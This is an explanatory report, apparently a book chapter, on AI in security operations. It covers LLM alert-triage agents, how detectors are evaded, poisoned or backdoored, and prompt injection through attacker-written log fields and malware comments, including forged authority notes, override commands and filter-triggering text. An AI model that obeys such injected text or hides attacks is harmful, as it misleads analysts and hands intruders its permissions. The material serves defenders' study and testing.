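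Across the five approaches, only 211 of the 602 wrong dismissals followed an investigation that found no records. In the other 391, the agent had some records and still got the answer wrong. Attacks that leave few traces may also be harder to recognise, which would strengthen the association without any fault in the agent's reasoning. Still, Tsegai and colleagues found that four of the five approaches gathered fewer records before dismissing an alert than before escalating one. An agent should gather more before dismissing an alert, because analysts may never see a dismissed alert. The agent that cleared the payroll clerk's login made the same mistake.

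Asking the model to check its own work made the results worse. Self-Refine corrected 16 wrong verdicts but made 79 correct ones wrong, while CoVe corrected 25 and made 132 wrong. The two methods erred in opposite directions, with Self-Refine increasing false alarms from 8 to 65 and CoVe reducing the number of attacks caught from 121 to 67. Self-Refine had retrieved no new record in 74 of its 95 verdict changes, so it was usually rereading the same evidence with its earlier reasoning still in view.

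### A design that separates the roles

Tsegai and colleagues then built an agent system around these failures. AIDA (Adversarial Investigation and Dialectical Analysis) divides the work as follows:

1. A language model called the Strategist requests up to five searches. An ordinary program runs them and records the results in a ledger that allows additions but no changes. An empty search counts as an open gap unless it supports a harmless explanation.
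2. The Strategist commits to a verdict and cites the entries that support it.
3. The Adversary, working from the ledger and the verdict without the Strategist's reasoning, looks for contradictions and missing evidence.
4. The Judge decides, or orders another round of searches, up to three rounds in all. To escalate, it needs concrete evidence of malicious activity. To dismiss, it needs positive evidence that the activity is harmless, or an investigation complete enough to justify closing the alert.

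In one case, the Strategist classified seven successful mail logins to one account within three minutes as an attack, with 95% confidence. The Adversary objected that there had been no failed logins and no outside address, and that a mail program reconnecting would look the same. The Judge correctly dismissed the alert.

On the same 1,247 alerts and with the same model, AIDA missed 7 attack alerts (a false-negative rate of 3.1%), compared with 91 (40.4%) for Direct-Prompt. AIDA's F1 score was 0.958. It sent 18.4% of alerts to analysts, and each alert cost about 11 cents and took 12.7 seconds.

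The debate between the roles contributed less to this than the design suggests. The Judge overturned 31 of the Strategist's verdicts, all of them false alarms, which usefully reduced the number of false alarms from 43 to 12. Since every case also ended in the first round, the Strategist must already have identified every attack that AIDA caught. In a smaller comparison on 300 alerts, the Strategist alone reached an F1 of 0.917 with less than a fifth of the text, against 0.952 for the full system. The difference in F1 was too small to be statistically reliable.

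The Strategist's instructions probably explain much of the gain. They tell the model that missing an attack is worse than raising a false alarm, that a search that finds nothing does not prove an alert is harmless, and that the alert's text may be the only sign of a scanning attack. None of the five simpler approaches required a fuller investigation before dismissing an alert. A SOC could add such instructions to an existing agent with almost no effort.

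The benchmark is also easier than it looks. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from two rules about web-server errors, and no harmless alert in the sample came from either rule. Escalating every alert from those two rules and dismissing the rest would miss only 5 attack alerts, raise no false alarms and reach an F1 of 0.989, higher than AIDA's. The agents had no labelled examples from which to learn this shortcut, but a high score here still mostly reflects recognising mass scanning of a web server. AIDA missed four of the five attack alerts that came from other activity. Five alerts are too few to estimate a miss rate, but one of the four it missed was for an intruder gaining administrator rights, which is far more serious than a scan.

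AIDA caught 19 of 20 attack alerts in a second recording, which had more varied attacks, including password cracking and data theft. It raised false alarms on 2 of the 317 harmless alerts. With only 20 attack alerts, its true recall on such data could plausibly be anywhere from about 76% to 99%.

AIDA's precision also depends on the base rate. Its published precision was 95%, but attacks made up 18% of the main sample, and it flagged about 1.2% of the harmless alerts. If its error rates were the same in the earlier example, with 1,000 false alerts and 10 true ones, it would pass on about 12 false alerts and nearly all the true ones, for a precision of roughly 45%. In a SOC where only 1 alert in 10,000 is an attack, it would pass on about 117 false alerts for each true one. Analysts would welcome having 118 alerts to read instead of 10,000, but fewer than 1 in 100 of those would be an attack.

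Results do not carry over from one model to another either. With five openly available models, AIDA's F1 on the 300 alerts ranged from 0.098 to 0.952. The best model was one of the smallest, so a buyer can't rely on size to choose a model.

### When one tool depends on another

An agent's evidence often comes from other software, which also makes mistakes. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, measured how language models respond to such mistakes when looking for vulnerabilities in code. The models received notes from a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. This task differs from alert triage, but it allows a cleaner experiment because the model has all the code it needs to check each note.

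The study used 916 pairs of functions written in C or C++. Each pair consisted of a function with a known vulnerability and its repaired version. Liu and Gao kept the code the same and varied the notes. Some notes were true, some were false assurances, such as a claim that line 12 checks a value when it does not, and some were false alarms, which claimed that a check was missing when it was there. The false notes represent what an outdated or faulty analyser might report without any attacker's help. Eleven model configurations from four vendors carried out 16,572 audits.

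True notes raised accuracy by only about 2 percentage points in the two configurations that received all of them, which could be chance. False assurances lowered detection. One model, deepseek-chat, found 75% of the vulnerabilities when it had true notes about the relevant operations, but 64% when it had false assurances about the same ones. In two other models, detection fell by 19 points. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy, and deepseek-chat cleared more of the repaired functions with them (79% instead of 67%).

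The models' answers suggest why. When deepseek-chat was told that a check was missing, it went to look for it, and it disputed 80% of the false alarms. When it was told that a check was present, it tended to move on, and it disputed only 28% of the false assurances. But when Liu and Gao asked it to verify each claim in a separate step, it refuted 76% of the false assurances, close to the 79% for false alarms.

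Liu and Gao fixed their hypothesis before testing seven more models, which makes the finding more credible. On average, false assurances moved verdicts 11 points towards "safe", while false alarms moved them 6 points away from "vulnerable". The difference between the two shifts was about 16 points (95% confidence interval 10 to 24). The pattern had exceptions, including one model that called nearly everything vulnerable and hardly responded to either kind of note.

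Telling the models to be careful did not reliably solve the problem. Instructing deepseek-chat to treat assurances as claims to verify raised its accuracy under false assurances by 18 points on the functions the researchers had used to choose that instruction. On new functions, the gain was 8 points and could have been chance. It worked better to check the claims in a separate step and then show the model which ones the code contradicted. On 300 unseen pairs, this raised deepseek-chat's accuracy under false assurances from 54% to 66%. For a second model, the gain was half as large and not statistically significant.

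The likely danger for a SOC is that an agent will stop investigating when a malware scanner reports "no threats found". Nobody has shown this on real alerts using Liu and Gao's method. But the agents in ALERT-BENCH responded to empty searches in much the same way, and in both studies the model did worst with information that suggested it could stop looking.

### What does 99.7% agreement mean?

Stellar Cyber, which sells SOC software, reports a much more reassuring figure. In 2026 it announced the results of what it calls an independent study, which Help Net Security published as *Stellar Cyber's Auto-Triage AI matches human analysts 99.7% of the time*. Over 124 days of customer trials, the company's triage tool judged 138,475 alerts and reached the same verdict as human analysts on 99.7% of them. The data came from reports that customers submitted at the end of their trials. According to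 Stellar Cyber, the tool closed 64% of the alerts as false positives, escalated 15% as real threats and classed the rest as informational.

Agreement with analysts doesn't measure accuracy, because if the tool and the analyst both close an attack as harmless, the missed attack counts as a success. When attacks are rare, the agreement rate can also be high even if the tool misses all of them. Suppose a SOC has 1,000 alerts, 3 of them attacks, and the tool closes every alert as harmless. A perfect analyst would agree with the tool on 99.7% of the alerts, although it missed all 3 attacks.

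Stellar Cyber's tool clearly isn't that bad. It escalated 15% of the alerts, and if analysts accepted nearly all of those as real, a tool that closed everything would have agreed with them only about 85% of the time. The announcement says the tool's models learned from phishing, where real threats make up a larger share of reports than of most SOC queues. So the 99.7% agreement rate probably reflects real skill at sorting routine cases, but it doesn't show how the tool handles the few cases that matter most. Tool and analyst disagreed on about 415 alerts, and the announcement doesn't say how many of these were attacks that the tool had closed. If the trials had included 50 serious intrusions and the tool had closed them all, the agreement rate would have fallen by less than 0.04 percentage points.

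The analysts' verdicts may not have been independent of the tool's either. According to the announcement, the tool closes false positives before a person opens them. An analyst who sees the tool's verdict first may accept it without investigating, in which case agreement partly measures the analyst's willingness to defer to the tool. Elastic, another security company, has a similar problem. It tracks its agents' errors by comparing their verdicts with the reasons analysts give for closing alerts, but the agent's verdict is already on the alert when the analyst chooses a reason.

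Even the number of alerts behind the percentage is uncertain. Stellar Cyber's manual, *Alert Auto Triage*, lists "inconclusive" as a possible finding, and the announcement doesn't explain how the rate accounts for such cases. A tool that sets aside the hard cases will agree with people more often on the rest. *Stellar Cyber's Auto-Triage AI Achieves 99.7% Accuracy in Security Alerts*, a summary by the news aggregator ThreatCluster, reports 8,047 alerts closed and 1,875 escalated. If those are the 64% and the 15%, the tool made only about 12,500 decisions. An aggregator's summary is weak evidence, and this one's headline changes "agreement" to "accuracy", but both counts imply about the same total.

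Other vendors' percentages can be just as hard to use. Rapid7 (2025) advertises a "99.93% benign alert closure rate". If this is the share of harmless alerts that its system closes, a system that closed every alert would score 100%.

CrowdStrike's *Teaching AI to Reason Through Detection Triage* reports more useful figures, from a test on real alerts from Windows computers. At the confidence level CrowdStrike proposes for automatic handling, 99% of the alerts its model labelled as attacks were real attacks, and the model identified 53.0% of the attacks in the test. Of the alerts it labelled harmless at that level, 98% were harmless. At that rate, about 20 of every 1,000 alerts closed automatically would be real attacks, and a buyer can decide whether that is acceptable. The buyer would still have to repeat the test on its own alerts, because the rate depends on how common attacks were in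 CrowdStrike's sample.

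## How can attackers fool or corrupt a machine-learning detector?

Tests on ordinary records show a buyer how a detector handles events that nobody designed to fool it. Intruders have good reason to design events that will fool it, and some can tamper with the detector itself.

In the payroll example, the intruder's login scored 0.87 and the alert threshold was 0.80. The intruder could lower that score in three ways. In an evasion attack, the intruder changes only the input, making the login resemble the clerk's usual ones closely enough to score 0.70. In a poisoning attack, the intruder adds misleading records to the detector's training data, and the next version of the detector gives the unaltered login a 0.70. With a backdoor, the login still scores 0.87 unless it carries the hidden trigger described earlier, such as a certain device name, which drops the score to 0.05.

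*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a report from the US standards institute NIST, classifies attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Evasion requires control over the data that the detector scores, and poisoning requires control over some of its training data. The report classes most backdoors as poisoning, though the attacker needs both kinds of control, first to plant the trigger and later to present it. Someone who can alter the model or the training software can also plant a backdoor, which matters to the many SOCs that use a vendor's model. Instructions hidden in the logs that a language model reads belong to a separate part of the taxonomy.

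The earlier example of 10,000 logins showed that ordinary accuracy tests reveal little about evasion, but some researchers have run no other tests. *A First-Principles Evaluation of Graph-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) examined detectors that represent a network as a web of connections, and found that their developers had originally tested them only on clean traffic. Good results on clean traffic can't replace evasion tests, because the relationship between accuracy and robustness is still poorly understood, according to *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026).

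### Altered malware still has to run

Much of the early research on evasion used images. A researcher who knows how an image classifier works can calculate which small changes to the pixels will mislead it most, and then make them. The result is still a valid image.

Software is harder to alter in this way. A malware detector usually converts a program into a list of features, such as the permissions it requests and the functions it calls. The same calculation might call for adding one feature and removing another, but there may be no working program with those features. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) discuss this as the inverse feature-mapping problem in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*. Code that adds a wanted feature often adds unwanted ones too, which they call side-effect features.

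A realistic attack must meet four constraints. The attacker must have a practical way to change the program, and the changed program must still do what the original did. It must also look plausible to a person who inspects it, and the changes must survive routine processing, such as a step that removes unused code. Past attacks on malware detectors often failed to meet one of these constraints. For example, some changed only a list of declared permissions, which a simple check for unused permissions would undo.

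The constraints make attacks harder to build but don't prevent them. Using 170,000 Android apps from 2017 and 2018, Pierazzi and colleagues met all four constraints and evaded both DREBIN, a leading detector, and a version of it that other researchers had hardened against evasion. Producing an altered app took minutes on average.

Attackers can add a lot of harmless code to malware without the user noticing, whereas changes to an image must be small enough that it still looks like the original. A defence that only withstands small changes may therefore be of little use against malware.

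### The Cylance bypass

In 2019, the Australian security company Skylight Cyber found a simple way to evade Cylance's machine-learning antivirus product. Skylight found that the model strongly favoured files resembling a particular video game. SC Media attributed this to a whitelist that Cylance's programmers had made for some of the game's files, perhaps to avoid false alarms. When Skylight added harmless text from the game to malware, the product classified the malware as benign, although the malicious code had not changed.

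Skylight reported, in an account that the AI Incident Database reproduces, that the method worked on all ten of the leading malware programs of May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger sample of 384. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, put the reported rate at about 85% and noted that Cylance's own tests had found 50%. Cylance also disputed Skylight's description of the method as a "universal bypass".

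The dispute over the success rate matters less than it seems to, because even at 50%, an attacker with three unrelated malware programs would have a 7 in 8 chance of getting at least one through. CERT/CC judged that an attack would take little effort at either rate. Ordinary testing probably would not have revealed the weakness, since malware writers had no reason to include text from that game.

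### How well do current detectors resist evasion?

The most detailed recent measurements concern Android malware. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) trained an attacking program to alter malware using harmless code fragments chosen from a fixed collection. They trained it against a substitute detector, then gave it 20 attempts per malware sample against the real target. The target returned only a label of malicious or benign for each version.

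The study tested seven detectors and three ways of describing an app, using malware that every detector caught before it was altered. The attacker evaded detection with 78.8% of the samples on average. When its practice detector was of the same type as the target, the rate was 96.6%, after an average of 3.6 attempts. A version of the attack that chose alterations at random still succeeded with 59.4%, so much of the problem is that the detectors are fragile, and an attacker needs little skill to exploit this.

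Commercial antivirus products did much better in a different test. In *PhantomCall* (2026), researchers altered Windows malware to fool two research models, then scanned 5,029 of the altered files with four antivirus engines newly installed in April 2026. Between 14% and 18% of the files evaded each of the three commercial engines. An older attack, MalGuise, had evasion rates of 15% to 16% with a sample of the same size. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) also found that most of ten leading antivirus products resisted altered malware well, but some of the other engines on VirusTotal, which scans files with about 70 engines, were highly vulnerable.

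The gap between 79% and 14–18% is partly because commercial engines combine several detection methods, and an alteration that fools one may not affect the others. The tests also differed. The Android attacker could try again after each failure, whereas the Windows files had been altered to fool other models and each engine scanned them only once. An attacker who bought one of the commercial products and practised on it would probably do better than 18%.

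Attackers don't always need such methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of phishing pages that sent 4,600 uncertain cases to analysts. Researchers found 100 deliberately deceptive pages among these cases, which used simple tricks such as cropping, masking or blurring images. Several of the best-known evasions of commercial security products, including the one at Cylance, were demonstrations by researchers. They show that the weakness exists, but not how often criminals exploit it.

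### Training a detector on attacks

The obvious remedy is to show the detector altered malware during training, with the correct label. This is called adversarial training, and its aim is to solve the following problem:

min<sub>φ</sub> E<sub>(x, y) ∼ D</sub> [ max<sub>x′ ∈ Δ(x)</sub> L(f<sub>φ</sub>(x′), y) ]

*f* is the detector and φ is its adjustable settings. *D* is the source of the training samples, each a program *x* with its correct label *y*. Δ(*x*) is the set of altered versions of *x* that the defender considers possible, and *L* is a penalty that grows as the detector's answer gets further from the correct label. The inner part (max) selects the altered version with the largest penalty. The outer part (min) adjusts the settings to make the average (E) of these worst-case penalties as small as possible.

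Suppose a malicious program scores 0.95 undisguised, 0.60 with one disguise and 0.20 with another. The inner step picks the version that scores 0.20, and the outer step adjusts the detector until that version scores higher. The search then starts again, because a different disguise may now be the most effective.

McFadden and colleagues repeated this for 15 rounds on each of their seven detectors. They then tested the hardened detectors against attackers with full access to the model, including its scores. On average, the attack used in training succeeded with 9.9% of samples, and an attack the detectors had not trained against succeeded with 16.3%. One detector missed 51.2% of the samples altered by the second attack, so a buyer can't assume the average applies to a particular product.

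How many malicious samples a detector missed depended heavily on which attack it was trained against. Detectors trained against the second attack, which always takes the step that looks best at the time, missed 35.6% of that attack's samples and 62.4% of the first attack's. The first attack tries many routes during its own training, so it gives the detector more varied examples.

Hardening also makes a detector worse at classifying unaltered apps, at least at first. In the first month of use, the average F1 score fell from 80.4 to 74.8 (out of 100). Individual detectors lost between almost nothing and 18 points. One likely reason is that a detector trained to flag a disguise will also flag some harmless programs that contain the same code. F1 doesn't show how much of the loss came from false alarms, which a SOC would need to know. Over three years the hardened detectors did slightly better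 than the originals, with an average F1 of 29.5 against 26.7, but both scores are poor because malware had changed so much by then.

The protection depends on Δ(*x*), the defender's list of possible alterations. McFadden and colleagues tested this by hardening the detectors with only half of the code fragments. An attacker limited to the same half succeeded with 8.7% of samples, while an attacker with the full collection succeeded with 91.3%. The protection was largely limited to alterations that used the fragments included in the hardening.

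Defenders can keep adding new attacks to the training data. In a three-year test, detectors updated monthly with new malware but no altered samples kept an average F1 of 49.8, yet the full-access attacker evaded them 98.2% of the time. Adding newly generated attacks to each update cut evasion to 0.6% and lowered F1 only slightly, to 49.0. However, the attacker used the same strategy throughout the test. Real attackers would adapt to the updates, so 0.6% is probably too low.

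### Corrupting what the detector learns

Retraining also carries a risk because it lets attackers influence the next version, as when a SOC retrains a filter on its analysts' verdicts. Vassilev and colleagues note a similar problem in industrial plants, where detectors often learn from data collected during operation. An attacker who imitates faulty sensor readings during that period can teach the detector to accept them.

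Attackers have tried poisoning outside the laboratory. Around 2016, they sent millions of emails to try to corrupt Gmail's spam filter so that later malicious messages would get through. In another case, someone submitted many similar but not identical samples of a ransomware family to VirusTotal to make classifiers mislabel that family. Both systems kept learning from material that outsiders could supply.

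Some poisoning is easy to notice. In an attack on spam filters published in 2008, researchers trained the filter on data that included spam filled with words from legitimate emails. The filter learned to treat those words as suspicious and blocked much more legitimate mail. Such an attack aims to make the filter so annoying that its owner stops using it, and the damage shows up in the filter's precision and accuracy.

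Targeted poisoning is much harder to notice because it changes the verdict on only a few chosen samples. If it causes 5 extra errors in a test of 10,000 files, accuracy falls by 0.05 percentage points, too small a drop to prompt an investigation. The test may not even include the chosen files. And if the attacker has also corrupted the labels in the test data, the detector's wrong answers will count as correct.

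Detectors with backdoors also pass ordinary tests. An attacker may not need to falsify labels to plant a backdoor. Malware researchers often collect files from public platforms and label them with antivirus software, so an attacker can supply harmless files that contain the trigger and let others correctly label them as harmless. The detector then learns to associate the trigger with harmless files. Vassilev and colleagues cite work by Severi and colleagues, who planted such backdoors in detectors for Windows programs, PDF files and Android apps. Two established methods of cleaning training data failed to stop them.

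Cleaning methods look for records that differ from the rest, and they work best when the attacker has corrupted a large share of the data. Other methods inspect the finished model for signs of a trigger, but most of them assume a fixed pattern and come from research on images. More fundamentally, Khaddaj and colleagues showed that, without further assumptions about the attack, nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a pattern that occurs naturally in the data. For example, text from the game worked much like a trigger in the Cylance model, although no attacker had planted it.

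### Can anyone prove that a detector is robust?

In 2019, Taddeo, McCutcheon and Floridi argued against trusting security AI partly because nobody can test its robustness exhaustively. They are right about testing. If a detector uses 10,000 features that are each on or off, there are about 2.7 × 10<sup>33</sup> ways to add just ten of them to a program that has none. A computer checking a billion combinations a second would need more than 10<sup>16</sup> years to check them all.

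Testers therefore try the attacks they can think of, and a low success rate may only mean that they chose weak ones. Vassilev and colleagues report that Tramèr and colleagues designed new attacks for 13 published defences and got past all of them. Adding a second model to detect altered inputs doesn't avoid the problem, because Tramèr has shown that detecting them is as hard as classifying them correctly.

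Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that no alteration within a stated limit will change the detector's verdict on a given input, including alterations that nobody has tested. One way to obtain this guarantee is formal verification, which analyses the network's calculations directly. It gives strong assurance, but it needs a lot of computation, supports only some kinds of calculation and is hard to apply to large models.

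Randomised smoothing works with larger models. Instead of classifying an input once, the detector classifies many copies, each with random noise added to its features, and returns the most common verdict. If a large majority agree, a small change to the input can't overturn the result. With two possible verdicts, the guaranteed distance is

*R* = *σ* × Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*),

where *σ* is the amount of noise, *p* is the share of noisy copies that receive the winning verdict, and Φ<sup>−1</sup> converts that share into a number of standard deviations. In practice *p* is an estimate, so the guarantee holds with high confidence and not with complete certainty.

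For *σ* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.99, *R* is about 1.16. Switching one on/off feature moves a program a distance of 1, and switching *k* of them moves it √*k*. The guarantee therefore covers any single change but not two together, which move the program about 1.41. Covering 100 added features, a distance of 10, would take noise of about *σ* = 4.3 with the same 99% majority. That much noise would hide the difference between "on" and "off", and the detector could hardly tell malware from anything else. Since malware can carry plenty of added code, an attacker can make far more changes than the guarantee covers.

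Similar guarantees exist for poisoning. A team can divide its training data into 100 separate parts, train a model on each and let the models vote. If 70 vote "malicious" and 30 vote "harmless", an attacker has to change at least 20 votes to produce a tie. Each added record affects only one model, so up to 19 poisoned records cannot change the verdict. But each model learns from only 1% of the data, which tends to make it less accurate, and an attacker who can submit thousands of files can exceed the 19-record limit.

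The 2019 claim therefore needs a qualification. Although testing every input is impossible, a certificate can justify relying on a detector within the limit the certificate states. For malware, current certificates cover too few of the changes an attacker can make to justify leaving a detector unsupervised. They also guarantee only that the verdict will stay the same, whether or not it is correct, so a detector that called every file harmless would be perfectly robust.

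## How can attackers steer a language model that reads security data?

Copilots and agents read text, so an intruder can try to influence them by writing a sentence. In this attack, called prompt injection, a language model treats text placed in its input as an instruction instead of as data. Prompt injection takes much less skill than an evasion attack in which the intruder rebuilds a malicious program, changing the features a detector scores, until the detector classifies it as harmless.

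### Logs that attackers write

In another version of the payroll example, the intruder goes to the payroll system's login page and types a forged note into the username box. The note is written as if from the SOC's administrator and says that the team has already cleared this activity. The login fails, and the system records the attempted username, as it should. An hour later, an analyst asks the copilot to summarise the morning's failed logins. The copilot sends the model one piece of text containing the vendor's instructions, the analyst's question and the log records, including the forged note.

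Outsiders write many of the fields that defenders log. A visitor to a website chooses which web address to request and can put anything in the user agent, a line that normally gives the browser's name and version. Outsiders also choose the subject lines of emails, the domain names that malware looks up and the comments inside a script. In a SOC, the logging system delivers this text to the AI tool, whereas in other settings an attacker has to place it in a web page or document and hope that somebody's AI tool opens it.

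*The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* (Cohen, 2026) compares the weakness to SQL injection, in which a website treats a visitor's text as part of a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately. Language models have no equally dependable separation. Developers mark which parts of the input are instructions and train the model to prioritize them, but this learned behavior sometimes fails.

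### An experiment with hostile log entries

In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) measured how often such text works. They generated sets of 200 artificial log entries, 120 of which recorded attacks such as logins with stolen passwords and database commands in web requests. They added hostile text to one field of each malicious entry and gave the entries to GPT-4o-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024. The model's task was to label each entry, summarise it or recommend a response.

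The hostile text took four forms:

- a direct command to ignore earlier instructions and call the entry harmless
- a false claim of authority, such as a note that seems to come from the SOC's administrator
- an imitation of trusted structure, in which characters that appear to end the log entry come before a forged verdict
- a direct command that looks like encoded text

Pandey and Bhujang tried each form without a defence and with three defences. Labelling puts tags around each field and warns the model that the contents are untrusted data. Filtering adds a program that replaces suspicious wording before the model reads it. Constrained output uses labelling without the filter and limits the answer to a few fixed forms. Counting no defence as one level, the four forms of text, four levels of defence and three tasks made 48 combinations.

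The table gives the percentage of malicious entries on which the two more successful forms worked. A label counts as a success for the attacker if it calls the entry harmless. Advice counts if it recommends doing nothing or discourages escalation. A summary counts if it follows the injected instruction, leaves out the attack or ends by wrongly calling the entry harmless. The last column averages all four forms over the three tasks.

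| Defence | Labels: authority | Labels: structure | Summaries: authority | Summaries: structure | Advice: authority | Advice: structure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68 | 17 | 49 | 96 | 34 | 39 | 26.6 |
| Labelling | 15 | 17 | 44 | 75 | 11 | 37 | 17.3 |
| Filtering | 22 | 22 | 35 | 27 | 21 | 8 | 13.2 |
| Constrained output | 33 | 16 | 24 | 38 | 20 | 10 | 11.8 |

Direct commands never made the model label a malicious entry as harmless, with or without a defence. They worked on at most 15% of summaries and 9% of recommendations, and commands that looked encoded never worked. Developers have probably trained the model to resist the best-known wording. All 48 combinations altered the malicious entries, so the study did not directly measure how often the model would have missed the attacks without the added text. But the 0% success rates show that the model could recognise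 the attacks, so the added text probably caused the failures in the table.

The average understates what an attacker could achieve, because half the results in it come from the two forms that rarely or never worked. If the attacker picks the better of the other two forms for each task, constrained output still fails on 33% of labels, 38% of summaries and 20% of recommendations, and filtering fails on 22%, 35% and 21%. With 120 entries per result, the larger percentages have a margin of error of 7 to 9 points, so the experiment doesn't establish which defence is better. Pandey and Bhujang's tables also omit the 80 harmless entries in each set, so they don't show whether the defences caused more false alarms.

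False claims of authority changed 15% of the model's decisions when labelling was the only defence, but 33% when the model also had to choose from fixed answers. This increase is hard to explain. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that false authority sways more decisions towards "benign" when the model has only two answers to choose from. That explanation is doubtful because their own example of the fixed answers has three options, including "suspicious".

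### Summaries that leave out the attack

Pandey and Bhujang found that imitated structure ruined 96% of the summaries when there were no defences, yet none of those summaries explicitly labelled an entry "benign". A label requires one judgement, and the signs of an attack weigh against calling the entry harmless. A summary involves many smaller choices about what to mention or leave out and how to describe uncertainty. The hostile text can affect any of these choices, so the summary can mislead without containing a false statement.

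For example, a summary of the payroll intruder's activity might accurately say that an account had several failed logins and then a successful one, but omit the foreign address and the forwarding rule. A program that checks summaries for the word "benign" would not catch the omission, and an analyst might or might not notice it.

The count of zero is probably a little too low, because the scoring rule apparently missed at least one case. In the one summary the paper quotes, the model describes an obvious database attack as routine traffic and adds that it "has been classified as benign". Still, most of the ruined summaries seem to have failed through omission or mild wording.

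The models in Liu and Gao's code experiment had a similar weakness. They often accepted false assurances that a check was present without looking for it. Injected text can exploit this without containing any command. For example, a forged note saying that the team has already investigated could lead the model to stop looking.

### Do newer models resist better?

GPT-4o-mini is several generations older than the models on sale in late 2026, and artificial logs lack the shortened and garbled fields of real ones. Pandey and Bhujang's work also shows how quickly such results can go out of date. Their simulated analyst, based on earlier injection research, predicted that direct commands would change 92% of labels when no defense was in place, but the commands changed 0% of the real model's labels. Their figures of 68% and 96% may be equally poor predictions for a current model.

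The study also tested each entry separately. An intrusion usually leaves several entries, which makes it harder to hide, but an intruder can put the same text in every one, and the model may make the same mistake each time. If a copilot reads the entries together, one forged note might make it misjudge the whole incident.

Cloudflare's *Prompt Injection Attacks on AI Security Auditors* (2026) reports a test on seven unnamed models, including several it calls frontier models. Cloudflare runs customers' scripts on its network and uses AI to look for abusive ones. In March 2026 it found a script with thousands of lines of comments, in several languages, stating to any AI reader that the code was safe. Its researchers then added similar comments to 100 scripts they knew to be malicious or abusive, and tested the models on the altered scripts in 18,400 calls.

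One of the cheaper models flagged 90% of the original scripts but only 67% once they contained 20 injected comments. Small numbers of comments barely changed a frontier model's detection rate, but that rate was only about 67% to begin with, so it caught no more of the altered scripts than the cheaper model did. With 1,000 comments in a script, most models became more likely to flag it, and the frontier model's rate rose to 76%.

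Cloudflare considers the comments' share of the file more important. Average detection fell from 67.3% to 53.3% when comments made up less than 1% of the file, and it reached 99% when they made up more than a quarter. File size probably explains some of this, because twenty comments are a tiny share of a large file. The models flagged nearly all scripts under 500 kilobytes but only 12% to 18% of those over 3 megabytes, regardless of what the comments said. Burying the malicious code in a large legitimate library worked better than adding comments that described the code as safe.

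Attackers can also still steer some current products by claiming to have permission. IT Brew's *What’s the answer when LLMs aid cyber adversaries?* describes an August 2026 study by Talos, Cisco's research team, of real attackers' prompts to tools including Claude Code, Gemini and Codex. Most of the time, the attackers simply said they were allowed to do something and the model complied. They typed to the model directly, which is easier than reaching it through a log, but the result suggests that models are still vulnerable to false claims of authority.

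### Malware with messages for AI analysts

Before these experiments, attackers had already begun putting messages to AI analysis tools in their malware. In *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, Fetterman (2026) examined 84 samples from four malware families, collected between January 2025 and July 2026. The earliest family, FRUITSHELL, is a script that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. A comment at the top of the script claims that it only generates prime numbers and needs no analysis. Over the following 15 months, at least four other actors copied the comment word for word into nine more scripts. This doesn't show that the comment worked, since copying it takes little effort.

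In Talos's tests, the best techniques produced the attacker's desired result in about 35% of runs. Several individual attempts did worse. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes a malware prototype containing a command to ignore all previous instructions. The command failed against the models the company tried. Check Point's own AI system flagged the file as malicious and noted the injection attempt, according to Computing's *New malware discovered that tries to manipulate AI into declaring it harmless*. The text can also help defenders detect the malware. Koi's *Two years, 17k downloads* describes a package on npm, a public library of JavaScript code, that contained an unused sentence vouching for the code, and that sentence triggered Koi's detection.

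Other attackers try to prevent the model from giving any answer. Cohen, who works for the security company JFrog, examined a package from the Shai-Hulud malware campaign that opened with text on a subject AI providers block, weapons. He gave the file to several models in June 2026, with these results:

- Claude's safety filter blocked the analysis in the chatbot, through the programming interface and inside Claude Code.
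- Gemini's filter blocked it through the programming interface, but the chatbot caught the malware.
- ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a copy of Qwen on a local computer identified both the malware and the planted text.

Cohen saw a blocked answer begin to describe the suspicious code before the safety filter replaced it with a refusal. Claude and Gemini had not mistaken the file for a harmless one, so the attack works only if the scanner treats a missing answer as a clean result. The test covered one file, and providers can change their filters at any time.

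Published analyses of other malware with the same aim report no successful use. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes a Mac program, linked to North Korea, that contains 38 fake system messages about faults such as full disks and expired sessions. The messages imitate the format of an automated analysis tool, apparently to make an agent abandon its work. ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026) describes a script that a Russia-aligned group used against a target in Ukraine, in which a comment asks for help with a nuclear weapon. Refusals do hinder defenders in real incidents. Cisco Talos' *The story behind the intelligence* reports that during a July 2026 breach at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the main cloud model there refused to analyse forensic data.

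Some attackers add harmless text instead of instructions. IT Brew's *Threat actors tailor prompt-injection tricks* reports phishing emails that contained a sportswear newsletter or an entire romance novel in type too small for people to see. The email security company Sublime Security counted a few dozen such cases in one week of May 2026 and did not see the method work. The method resembles the Cylance bypass, in which text from a video game made malware look harmless. ESET also mentions an npm package that repeated one phrase tens of thousands of times before its malicious code, to try to reach the limit on how much text the model can read. The low detection rates for large files in Cloudflare's test suggest that adding harmless text deserves more attention than adding commands.

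Published cases probably make these attacks look less effective than they are, because security companies write about files they caught, and an email that fooled the filter is less likely to appear in a report.

### When the model can act

Injected text that misleads a copilot can leave the analyst with a bad summary, but text that misleads an agent lets the attacker use the agent's permissions. An agent that can lock accounts might lock out the people responding to the attack. An agent that can change detection rules might add an exception for the intruder's address, and one that can read mailboxes and send messages might send confidential mail to an outsider. Computer scientists call such a program a confused deputy because it uses its legitimate powers for the wrong person.

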